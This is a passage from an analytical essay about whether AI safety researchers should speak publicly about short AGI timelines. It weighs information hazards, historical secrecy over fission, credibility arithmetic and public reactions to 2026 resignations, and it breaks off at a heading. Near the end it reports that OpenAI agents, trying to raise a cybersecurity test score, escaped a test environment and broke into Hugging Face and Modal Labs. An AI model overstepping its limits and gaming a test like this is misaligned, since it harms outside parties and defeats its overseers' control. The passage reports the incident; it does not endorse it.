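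If all the harm came from the first person to say that AGI was near, the principle no longer applied by late 2023. In the LessWrong post, for example, no player can change the outcome once another has published. But if attention builds up with each new speaker, every later essay is a separate act that its writer could misjudge. The principle would then still have applied to the first detailed case for short timelines from a respected safety researcher, even after Altman's posts.

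Someone who breaks a silence because others are already acting can also be wrong about the others. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that fission might lead to a bomb and vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on one and confided in colleagues. He later left the American bomb project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Researchers in 2025 knew that OpenAI was trying to build AGI, but they had to guess how close it was.

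A broader objection is that people who defied their peers have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour conformity. They raise the difficult case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that an imaginary vote could include outsiders who would have wanted the leak. They also concede that if a group is already biased against acting alone, conformity makes the bias worse. People with short timelines may well have had this bias, because they had their reputations to consider as well as the danger of a race.

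### How silence distorted expert opinion

In a 2021 LessWrong post, *What will the twenties look like if AGI is 30 years away*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked what people with "long timelines", meaning 20 years or more, expected of the coming decade. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion that calling 20 years "long" made a radical position sound like the consensus. The most thorough study Ngo knew of, by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, gave a median of about 35 years, and surveys of machine learning experts gave longer estimates. Ngo also complained that almost nobody had published a solid defence of shorter timelines.

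Kokotajlo agreed to use numbers instead of "short" and "long", but offered an explanation for the missing defences. People who expected AGI in less than 15 years often didn't say so in public, or were evasive about their arguments, because they worried about information hazards. The wider public also thought short timelines crazier than long ones. Kokotajlo called this weak evidence that people's timelines were longer than they would otherwise have been. As further evidence, Kokotajlo cited readers of an earlier post, who had given notably earlier dates based on their own reasoning than the dates they settled on after considering everything, including other people's views.

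Suppose 40 out of 100 experts expect AGI within 15 years, and half of those 40 keep quiet while everyone else speaks. An observer hears 20 out of 80 experts forecast AGI within 15 years and concludes that a quarter of experts hold this view, when the true figure is 40%. Some of the 40 may then defer to what looks like a larger majority and shift their own forecasts later, which makes the view look even rarer. Ngo and Kokotajlo both worried about this kind of cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. Ngo feared it was making timelines too short, while Kokotajlo feared it was making them too long.

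Nobody knows how large the distortion was. Kokotajlo was reporting an impression, and silence could also hide long timelines, as it did when Taylor's colleagues discouraged her from publishing her sceptical estimate.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Taylor made a harsher complaint in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". She argued that people had a financial incentive to predict that AGI was near, whether or not it was. Her example was Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019. The Human Brain Project received more than a billion euros but did not produce the simulation.

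Taylor thought secrecy made such predictions worse because nobody could check them. She had told a colleague about an organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that revealing them would bring AGI sooner. The colleague replied, "Wow, that's a really good lie! A lie that can't be disproven." Taylor thought this was the most likely explanation.

The MIRI employee who brought up the Space Shuttle was replying to this essay. The employee accepted that technology executives' forecasts were probably inflated, but thought physicists had been sensible to be secretive about whether nuclear weapons were possible. Outsiders might also mistake what researchers prioritize for what they predict. Someone with a 5% chance of having Lyme disease has good reason to act quickly without believing they have it, and a researcher may likewise plan for AGI in ten years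 without thinking that is the most likely date.

Another defender imagined a researcher, Alice, who correctly believes that a subject is dangerous to discuss but can't explain why without discussing it. If outsiders take her silence as a sign of dishonesty, she must either reveal the danger or lose her reputation for being right. A critic answered that Alice could still argue from historical or hypothetical cases, and that if she refused to do even that, she should expect people to doubt her. The critic added that if secretive researchers wanted interested outsiders to have better beliefs about AI strategy, they should generally discuss it in public, and that outsiders had good reason to distrust them if they wanted those beliefs to be worse.

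The critic is right about people who announce a conclusion and hide all their reasons for it, as the organisation in Taylor's anecdote came close to doing. The charge is much weaker against a researcher who says nothing about timelines, because that researcher makes no claim that others could disbelieve and raises no money from one.

### A silence that Stalin heard about

The wartime censorship of fission research kept Fermi's carbon measurement from the Germans, but it also backfired in the way Bostrom describes, by helping to draw Soviet attention to the idea it was meant to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched the journals for recent work on fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. As Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) recounts, he wrote to Stalin that both sides must be working on a bomb and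 that the Soviet Union needed its own programme, which Stalin promptly set up. Soviet spies had already reported on the British project, so the letter was not Stalin's only clue.

Flyorov could notice the gap because physicists had published on fission until 1940 and then stopped. Safety researchers had never regularly published AGI forecasts, so an outsider would have struggled to notice that any were missing. An organisation that said it had secret reasons for expecting AGI was far easier to notice.

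### What the announcements changed

By 2025 there was almost no risk left that MIRI's silence would alert rivals to the possibility of AGI, because Altman had already said on his blog that OpenAI knew how to build it.

The announcements changed how silence distorted the picture of expert opinion, and probably made the distortion worse. In 2021, silence made short timelines look rare. After the announcements, they looked common among people selling AI, so an observer who heard few independent researchers agree could reasonably conclude that the forecast was a sales pitch. Taylor's suspicion about near predictions and money now applied to companies raising billions of dollars. A researcher who had independently reached a similar date would have had to say so to offer some evidence against that suspicion.

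Silence also left the companies to explain what AGI would mean. They acknowledged the danger but presented it as a reason for careful companies like theirs to build AGI. The public was less likely to hear from people who expected AGI just as soon but thought nobody should build it yet.

The companies' forecasts were also hard to picture. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander launched *AI 2027*, a scenario written with several colleagues that runs from the present to AGI in 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030. In the interview *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, they explained that people heard Altman, Amodei and Musk promise AGI in three years and superintelligence in five, and thought it was crazy, because the AI they knew was a chatbot that could do little more than a Google search. The two men wanted to offer at least one concrete account of how it might happen. About a million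 people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks. Company leaders had been making forecasts for two years by then, but people evidently still wanted an explanation from someone else.

### What a weakened norm can still do

Szilard thought a broken agreement was still worth keeping. After Joliot's group published in March 1939, Szilard told Fermi that if the Americans kept withholding their papers, Joliot "would have to come around", because they would see his results without him seeing theirs. Weart adds that Pegram, who had to decide for Columbia, judged secrecy hopeless without knowing how many other laboratories Szilard's friends had recruited. People may abandon a norm because they underestimate how many others are keeping it, and nobody has counted the researchers who kept quiet about AGI.

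The failed attempt also helped the next one. Gregory Breit, who organised the censorship of 1940, had learned to worry about secrecy in long conversations with Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner. MIRI's statement that the effort "largely ended" with Joliot's refusal describes the first agreement better than the whole campaign.

Szilard's bargaining argument doesn't work for AGI timelines. Joliot needed to know what Columbia had measured, but OpenAI didn't need a safety researcher's forecast, so withholding it put no pressure on Altman. But even a weakened norm could reduce the number of people who speak. If 10% of a thousand researchers would publish an essay on short timelines without the norm and 1% would with it, the norm prevents 90 essays. It might also make the other ten more cautious, since someone who feels uneasy about publishing may write a careful paragraph instead of a manifesto.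 If each essay makes a race slightly more likely, the norm still has some value after Altman has spoken.

But the ten who still publish would tend to be those who saw the most benefit in speaking or cared least about the norm, and the researchers most worried about starting a race would be among the 990 who said nothing. This mattered less when the aim was to keep people from thinking about AGI at all. Once the companies had made AGI a public subject, the same norm kept some of the most cautious people out of the argument over whether to build it.

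## Whether independent voices add credibility

An investor may have heard Altman predict AGI a dozen times and still not believe it. Altman raises money from people who think AGI is near, so he has a reason to predict it whether or not it is true. A researcher who earns nothing from the forecast might change the investor's mind by repeating it, even without adding any new facts. This is the main reply to the argument that silence no longer protected anything. Company leaders had drawn a great deal of attention by 2025, but many who heard them did not believe them.

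### What a discounted forecast is worth

The likelihood ratio of a statement is the probability that someone would make it if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. A listener can calculate their new odds for the claim by multiplying their earlier odds by this ratio.

Suppose a listener gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, or odds of 1 to 9. A chief executive would call AGI near with probability 0.9 if it is near and 0.8 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, so the statement raises the listener's estimate only to about 11%. An independent researcher is more careful and would say the same thing with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.15 if it is false, a ratio of 4. If the researcher mostly repeats what the companies say, the probability of a false alarm might rise to 0.4, and the ratio would fall to 1.5.

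| What the listener has heard | Likelihood ratio of the latest statement | Chance that AGI is near |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 10% |
| A chief executive | 1.125 | 11% |
| The executive, then an independent researcher | 4 | 33% |
| The executive, then a researcher who mostly repeats the companies | 1.5 | 16% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how someone can be fully alert and still unconvinced. An investor who will fund an AGI company only if they put the probability at 20% or above would not invest after hearing the executive's forecast, but would after hearing the independent researcher's. The researcher would have moved the listener from 10% to 31% by speaking first, so the executive's earlier forecast barely reduced the researcher's effect.

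Silence can also change a listener's estimate. On the same figures, a researcher who feels free to speak says nothing with probability 0.4 if AGI is near and 0.85 if it isn't. A listener who hears nothing and assumes that researchers speak freely will therefore lower their estimate that AGI is near from 11% to about 6%, while one who knows that researchers are deliberately holding back should stay at 11%.

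### Should executives' forecasts count for so little?

In an online debate about AGI forecasts in 2025, one participant pointed out that people don't take crypto executives' word on the future of crypto, or tobacco executives' word on the safety of tobacco. Another recalled that almost every year since 2015, Elon Musk had promised fully self-driving cars within about a year. The writer they were criticising answered that someone who wants to know how fast cars will be in five years could reasonably ask the car industry. Executives do know things that outsiders don't, but it is hard to tell when they are reporting what they know.

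The online essay *AGI Hype* recommends treating the industry's talk of AGI as public relations at least as much as technical insight. It suggests that companies gain when politicians focus on AGI, because if AGI never comes, the companies will have escaped stricter rules on copyright, transparency and the concentration of power. Governments could instead get advice from universities, which still publish most AI research.

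Scott Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, his response to Altman's 2023 post. He asked readers to imagine an excellent climate change statement from ExxonMobil in which the company, having consulted the top environmentalists, promises to do everything they want once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might be touched at first, then wonder whether ExxonMobil planned to keep pumping oil until then, and whether it was simply lying. Alexander felt much the same about OpenAI, but he found its promises more believable than ExxonMobil's would be because there are real arguments for an AI company to move fast now and become careful later.

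Alexander was writing about promises of good behaviour. On forecasts, ExxonMobil would arguably be more credible than OpenAI. ExxonMobil stands to lose if people think climate change is dangerous, so its admission of the danger would be strong evidence. OpenAI loses little by saying that AGI is near, and may attract investors. Even a warning can be good for business. Alexander quotes the writer Brian Chau, who thought that a company sounds boastful when it calls itself exciting, but sounds both self-critical and exciting when it says its products might take over the world. Alexander wasn't sure whether this was too cynical, since OpenAI had talked about safety ever since it was founded.

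Some evidence suggests that a stake in AI doesn't force an executive to call AGI near or dangerous. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, collected statements about human extinction by the heads of the biggest technology companies. Apart from Musk, none of those then in charge had said plainly that AI might cause it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Lovely also noticed that Altman and Amodei had become more optimistic in public as their companies grew, which would be surprising if fear sold their products. A commenter objected that Altman might have used fear to win early funding and stopped once it became inconvenient.

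So 0.8 is probably too high for technology executives in general. It may be about right for the people who run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but for a different reason. Most people who start a company to build AGI already expect it to be possible fairly soon, and would go on saying so in many cases where they were wrong. Legg, for example, formed his forecast years before he had a company to promote. He therefore didn't make up the date for investors, but a listener can learn little from a forecast that old about what DeepMind has seen in its laboratories.

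### How independent are the independent researchers?

A safety researcher who has worried about AGI for 15 years and built a career on it might also call it near whether or not it is. Researchers at the companies usually have a salary and shares at stake. Those outside have often relied on a few funders, such as Open Philanthropy, whose advisers had their own views on timelines. Money for safety research is also easier to raise when people think AGI is coming soon.

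Researchers and executives also talk to one another. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes years of private discussion among them and the policymakers they could reach. Altman thanked Soares and Karnofsky for reading drafts of "Planning for AGI and beyond", and Legg wrote Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper with many safety researchers. When people in such a circle agree, a listener cannot simply multiply their ratios. After the executive and one independent researcher have brought the listener to 33%, a second researcher would raise the figure to 67% if truly independent, but only to about 43% if they had mainly absorbed the first researcher's views.

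Independent evidence matters as well as independent funding. METR tested AI models on tasks that it had timed people doing, so its finding depended on how often the models succeeded. A researcher who says that AGI must be near because Amodei sounds confident is only repeating Amodei's forecast, even if the researcher is more widely trusted.

Truly independent experts also disagree, often strongly. The computer scientist Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he, like many in his field with no formal ties to Silicon Valley, did not believe agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own. Most AI researchers surveyed in March 2025 doubted that scaling would lead to AGI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many machine learning experts know little about the main ideas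 in AI safety, and that the experts least familiar with these ideas are the least worried. The more worried experts may understand something their colleagues don't, or they may have studied AI safety because they were already worried.

A listener who hears only from researchers with short timelines will therefore be misled. Suppose that ten independent researchers, each as reliable as the one in the example, give their honest opinions after the executive has spoken. If four call AGI near and six do not, the listener's estimate should rise from 11% to about 26%. If only three call it near, the estimate should fall to about 4%. The estimates differ this much because the model assumes that the ten share no mistakes, whereas real researchers do share some. Still, one researcher's silence could badly mislead a listener who counts how many call AGI near, since it can reduce the count from four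 to three.

### Experiments and polls on whom people trust

Psychologists have long known that people respond to the source as well as the message. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) credits a 1951 experiment by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss with laying the groundwork for this research. They gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. Some readers thought an article on whether a practical nuclear-powered submarine was already possible came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others thought it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across the four topics tested, trusted sources changed opinions more than three times as much as less trusted ones.

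Four weeks later, the gap in persuasiveness between trusted and distrusted sources had closed. Readers seemed to have forgotten where they had read the claims, so those from distrusted sources became more persuasive. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, and later researchers found it hard to reproduce except under particular conditions. If it applies to claims about AGI, Altman's forecasts may have persuaded people who dismissed them at first, and independent researchers would have the largest advantage when they first speak.

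Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested in 1966 whether a disreputable speaker could gain credibility by arguing against his own interest. Their readers found a convicted criminal unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts, but at least as persuasive as a public prosecutor when he argued for tougher ones. This makes sense, because a criminal would seldom ask for tougher courts unless he meant it. An AI company's employee who says the company cannot control its product is in a similar position, unless listeners believe such talk raises the share price.

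Americans have little trust in AI executives. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a May 2026 Morning Consult survey on who should make decisions about AI. It found that 34% of adults did not trust AI chief executives at all, while 13% trusted them a lot. Independent scientists ranked highest, with 54% of adults trusting them a lot or somewhat. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies in late September, three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

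Independence does not guarantee trust. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, found that one adult in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, although university researchers were among the most trusted sources. The 15% of adults who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes a survey in which AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness and climate scientists 3.62, with no real change between 2024 and 2025. People may not distinguish academics who study AI from engineers at companies that sell it.

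Some of the people who most influence an AI race may not discount what executives say by much. In the Morning Consult survey, the 18% of adults who used AI several times a day trusted an AI chief executive over their member of Congress on regulation, by 44% to 34%. This group probably includes the investors and engineers most likely to join an AI company.

These polls all cover decisions or safety, and none measures how much people believe a forecast. The closest thing to a test of whether people believe a forecast from outside the companies comes from a Harvard talk in March 2026 about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes how the organisers gave the audience the same questions before and after the talk. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate that unimpeded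 AI development would end in extinction or something close to it rose from 50% to 70%. Among newcomers to the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

The newcomers had lived through three years of statements by company leaders, and a single evening's talk still persuaded most of them. But they had chosen to attend a talk on the end of humanity, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the arguments or the speaker persuaded them. The experts' reaction suggests that people who already know the case gain little from hearing it again.

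### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In seven posts, he accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them well but believed they had to build superintelligence before someone less responsible did.

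Coxon also wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their work might wipe out humanity before 2030, and that he was not saying so as a marketing stunt. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, while the company was preparing to go public. He told the site that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He did still own a stake in OpenAI.

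Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. FOX LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes the part of his post where he said he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about AI that improves itself, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had thought. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

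Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's post had over 110 million views within days, and described panic among people who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) put the count at 169 million by 13 September and quoted Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

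Very little of this was new. Amodei had told Axios the year before that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Musk had put the risk as high as 20%. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something as bad. When asked specifically about humans losing control of AI, the typical respondent said 10%, close to Hubinger's number. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) noted that, only days before Coxon resigned, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had warned that AI was entering a frightening phase.

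Two messages with much the same content came out within about a week of each other, and the one that caused the panic came from an unknown employee who had quit. This is hard to reconcile with the view that company leaders had left nothing for others to add.

Coxon's most useful testimony was probably about his colleagues. Many people had heard executives talk about extinction and assumed that they were selling something. Coxon and Hubinger told them that the fear was real, which gave them a reason to reconsider what the executives had said for years. In the worked example, a listener who becomes convinced that executives mean what they say might lower the chance that an executive would call AGI near when it isn't from 0.8 to 0.4. The executive's old forecast would then have a ratio of 2.25 instead of 1.125, and would move the listener from 10% to 20% instead of to 11%.

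But sincere people can be wrong. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, vouched for Coxon's good intentions and agreed that a substantial group at the leading companies shared his views. But he also thought that many of them, especially at Anthropic, were out of touch and worked with "a religious energy" that was bound to distort their judgement. If he is right, executives would often sincerely call AGI near even if it weren't, so proof of their sincerity is much weaker evidence than the example suggests.

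### Why other resignations had less effect

If credibility were the whole explanation, earlier resignations should have caused something similar. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024, complaining publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. Both knew more about safety than someone who trained models. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared how widely their posts spread and how Americans felt about AI data centres at the time.

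| Who resigned | When | Views | Public opinion on data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million | Barely an issue |
| Sharma, from Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in two days | Turning from an even split to opposition |
| Coxon, from Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days | Over 70% against one in their area |

Coxon's post reached roughly a hundred times as many people as Sharma's within seven months, though both came from Anthropic employees who had just quit. Their credibility can't have differed nearly that much, so the public mood must explain much of the difference in reach. By September, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. Early in the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of American workers were somewhat or very worried about losing their jobs or hours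 to AI. Gallup (2026) found that the share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39% in a year.

That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had also broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face's computers. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, the Fortune reporter Forlini (2026) thought this had given people a tangible example of AI going rogue and doing things that would be crimes if a person did them. Lambert compared the public to damp ground where people had been striking matches about AI risk for years, and wrote that events in 2026 had dried it out.

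An earlier experiment supports this explanation. Ten months before Coxon's post, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise people for long. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and concluded that people became more concerned when they heard about more immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. By September 2026 the public already had those worries, so Coxon could talk about extinction to people inclined to think badly of AI.

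Luck and planning also helped. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind *AI 2027*, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lichtenberg also points to an availability cascade, a term used by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible each time they encounter it and so repeat it to others. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was more credible than Leike or that he was right.

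Even so, Coxon's personal sacrifice and Hubinger's support probably helped. When a senior employee publicly agreed that his employer had no plan, it was hard to dismiss this as a former employee's grievance. The mood explains why people were ready to listen in September, but Altman's warnings came out in almost the same mood.

### "Receipts, proof, timelines"

Several journalists thought Coxon had said too little. Forlini complained that he named no project to shut down, proposed no law and published no emails or screenshots. Quoting a reality television star, she demanded "receipts, proof, timelines". Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News did not regard him as a whistleblower because he had revealed nothing private about either company.

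Vagueness weakens testimony. An employee who publishes an email showing that managers ignored a warning runs the risk that the company will show the email is fake or misleading. Calling the company reckless is less risky, and an employee might do it in many situations where the company was behaving normally. Coxon may not have had any such emails to publish. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would have to.

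The criticism applies to what Coxon said about the companies' conduct, but his claim about what their staff believed was specific, and colleagues could have denied it. Hubinger and Marks confirmed it under their own names, and another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Many people suspected that Hubinger's post was not a leak but calculated fear marketing of the kind Chau had described in 2023. That theory explains Hubinger better than Coxon, since an employee who wanted to profit from a higher share price would have stayed another two months. It is strained even for Hubinger, because he said Anthropic lacked a plan to control its future product, which is an unusual thing to tell prospective investors. Others called the post a communications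 blunder, and nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic planned it.

Coxon was also an insider, which limits what his case can show about researchers who kept quiet at MIRI or in universities. He could say what people at two leading companies believed because he had worked beside them. Outsiders lack that knowledge, and insiders who have it have usually absorbed the companies' assumptions too. Geoffrey Hinton tried to avoid this problem in May 2023 by leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the risks. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought general AI was decades away and no longer did. So a famous scientist who no longer answered to an employer was already saying that AGI might be near when the companies began to say it, which left less for other independent voices to add.

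### A dilemma for both sides

If independent researchers add no credibility, they could have announced short timelines after 2023 without making a race any worse, but nobody would have believed in AGI more because of them. If they do add credibility, speaking could have changed what people did, and researchers who kept quiet were still withholding credibility that Altman and Amodei could not supply. So anyone who says both that silence no longer protected anything and that the world badly needed to hear from researchers has to explain how both can be true. For example, the investor who needs 20% before funding an AGI company stays at 16% after hearing from a researcher with a ratio of 1.5, but passes 20% and funds another competitor after hearing from one with a ratio of 4.

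The case for silence is not much stronger. Its defenders can point to that investor, but the credibility that could help researchers persuade him to back AGI would also make their warnings more effective with everyone else. Defenders have to show that the additional people researchers convince would mostly build AGI rather than regulate it or stay away from it.

Researchers can speak about both how near AGI is and how dangerous it would be, and their listeners start with different beliefs. An investor like Masayoshi Son might already be 90% sure that AGI is near but give only a 10% chance that it would be disastrous. An independent researcher with a likelihood ratio of 4 on both questions would move him from 90% to 97% on nearness, which hardly matters, and from 10% to 31% on danger, which might. By 2025, then, the researchers' silence about dates did almost nothing to limit such an investor's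 belief that AGI was near, while their silence about danger withheld evidence that might have mattered to him. A government minister who starts at 10% on both questions would end at 31% on both, so hearing about the danger from researchers who also spoke about dates would come with a stronger belief that AGI is within reach.

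## Whether more credible warnings lead to racing or to caution

Suppose a trusted researcher persuades a government minister that AGI is near and dangerous. The minister could press for an international treaty, or fund a national project so that a more careless country doesn't get there first. The researcher's credibility makes the minister more likely to act, but not more likely to choose the treaty over the national project. Karnofsky called these two outlooks the caution frame and the competition frame, and whether credible researchers should speak depends on how many of their listeners hold each one.

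### The break-even share

Say that each listener who turns to caution does one unit of good, for instance by supporting regulation, and that each one who turns to racing does three units of harm. If a share *q* of the listeners who act turn to racing, the average effect of each is

*(1 − q) × 1 − q × 3 = 1 − 4q*

This is positive only if *q* is below 25%. More generally, if a racing listener does *k* times as much harm as a cautious one does good, speaking helps only when *q* is below 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). The threshold is 50% when the harm and the good are equal, and 10% when the harm is nine times the good.

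Credibility doesn't appear in the formula. It affects how many listeners the researcher moves to act, so it makes the total larger without changing its sign:

| Share who turn to racing | A little-known researcher moves 10 people | A trusted researcher moves 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +2 | +8 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −2 | −8 |

Most people who believe a warning do nothing about it, so they don't affect whether it does more good than harm. Of 100 people who believe the researcher, 80 might carry on as before, 15 turn to caution and 5 turn to racing. The good and the harm would then cancel out if each person who turned to racing did three times as much harm as each person who turned to caution did good.

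Counting how many people respond to a warning by racing can mislead, though, because some listeners have far more power than others. If a warning leads 99 voters to do one unit of good each and one finance minister to do 100 units of harm by racing, it has made things worse overall.

Nobody has measured *q*, and it probably isn't fixed. It may depend on who is speaking, or on how much the listener already knows.

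### Attaching the danger to the date

One account holds that independent researchers lower *q*. Until 2026, company leaders mostly presented AGI as an opportunity, and its danger as a reason for careful companies to build it. Outsiders can say that AGI is just as close and add that nobody knows how to control it. Suppose an executive and a researcher give the same date for AGI, and 40% of the people the executive moves to act turn to racing, compared with 15% of those the researcher moves. If each person who races still does three times as much harm as each cautious person does good, the executive does a net 0.6 units of harm per person moved to act, and the researcher does a net 0.4 units of good.

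This assumes that listeners take in the danger as well as the date. Karnofsky's friend did not, and OpenAI's founders seem to have taken in both and started a company anyway. It also depends on a clear contrast between what companies and outsiders say, which was fading by September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

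### The "valley of doom"

The other account is about governments. In 2025 a writer in the effective altruism movement described an "AGI awakeness valley of doom", a graph of how safe the world is against how "awake" the US government is to AGI. A fully awake government knows that superintelligence is possible and gives it high priority. It also understands that the first country to build it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on all the others. The argument has three stages:

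1. A government that has barely noticed AGI can still slow AI down for ordinary reasons, such as lost jobs, deepfakes or children's safety. Some politicians may also worry about extinction without making it a priority, which is how the writer explains Britain's AI Safety Institute. These efforts help, but may be too weak.
2. Once officials grasp the strategic advantage, they treat AI as a matter of national survival. Domestic worries lose out, and the threat they see is China rather than the AI. They race, and the world is at its least safe.
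3. A government that understands superintelligence fully sees that anyone's project could destroy it, including its own. It then has reason to seek a verified treaty, or a standoff in which each side is ready to sabotage the other's project.

Whether to alert a government to AGI therefore depends on how likely it is to move past racing to caution, and on how safe the world would be without the warning. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 40% if the government stays largely inattentive, 20% if it starts racing and never becomes cautious, and 80% if it becomes cautious. Alerting it is then worthwhile only if the chance that it becomes cautious is more than one in three. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe without the warning were 60%, that threshold would rise to two in three.

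The argument assumes that officials understand the potential gains before the danger, and that once they think in terms of national security, little else matters to them. As a counterexample to the second assumption, the writer notes that some American officials tried to treat COVID as a security threat, but economic concerns prevailed. The third stage also depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which the writer admits is controversial even among safety researchers.

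"Awakeness" is also an imprecise measure. The writer calls it a confused concept because it combines knowing about superintelligence, caring about it and having a view on who the enemy is. A defender of the theory could call every government that races half awake and every government that holds back fully awake. Testing the theory therefore requires judging alertness by something other than policy, such as whether officials talk about superintelligence and about losing control of it. The theory would then be in doubt if a government grew more alert and more cautious together, with no racing in between. It would also be in doubt if officials took extinction seriously and raced anyway, or if they had wanted to race all along and the warnings made no difference.

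The writer expected a frightening accident, or "warning shot", to help only if people blamed the AI itself. If they blamed terrorists or China, it could make racing more popular. Something close to the helpful kind of accident happened in the summer of 2026.

### The July letter

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents, which were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had also broken into another company, Modal Labs. No terrorist or foreign government was involved. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

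A week later, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist among the signatories, and Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 by 2 August. The statement didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) endorsed the request and stressed that it was about preparing mechanisms for later.

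This was hardly an outside warning, since Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The break-in evidently made it more urgent, but the companies' own findings had already led them in the same direction. On 4 June Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause, after disclosing that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its code. Years of argument by outsiders may have influenced how the signatories interpreted these events, but the sources can't show how much.

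One signatory, the OpenAI research scientist Alex Zhao, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

### Four chief executives in nine hours

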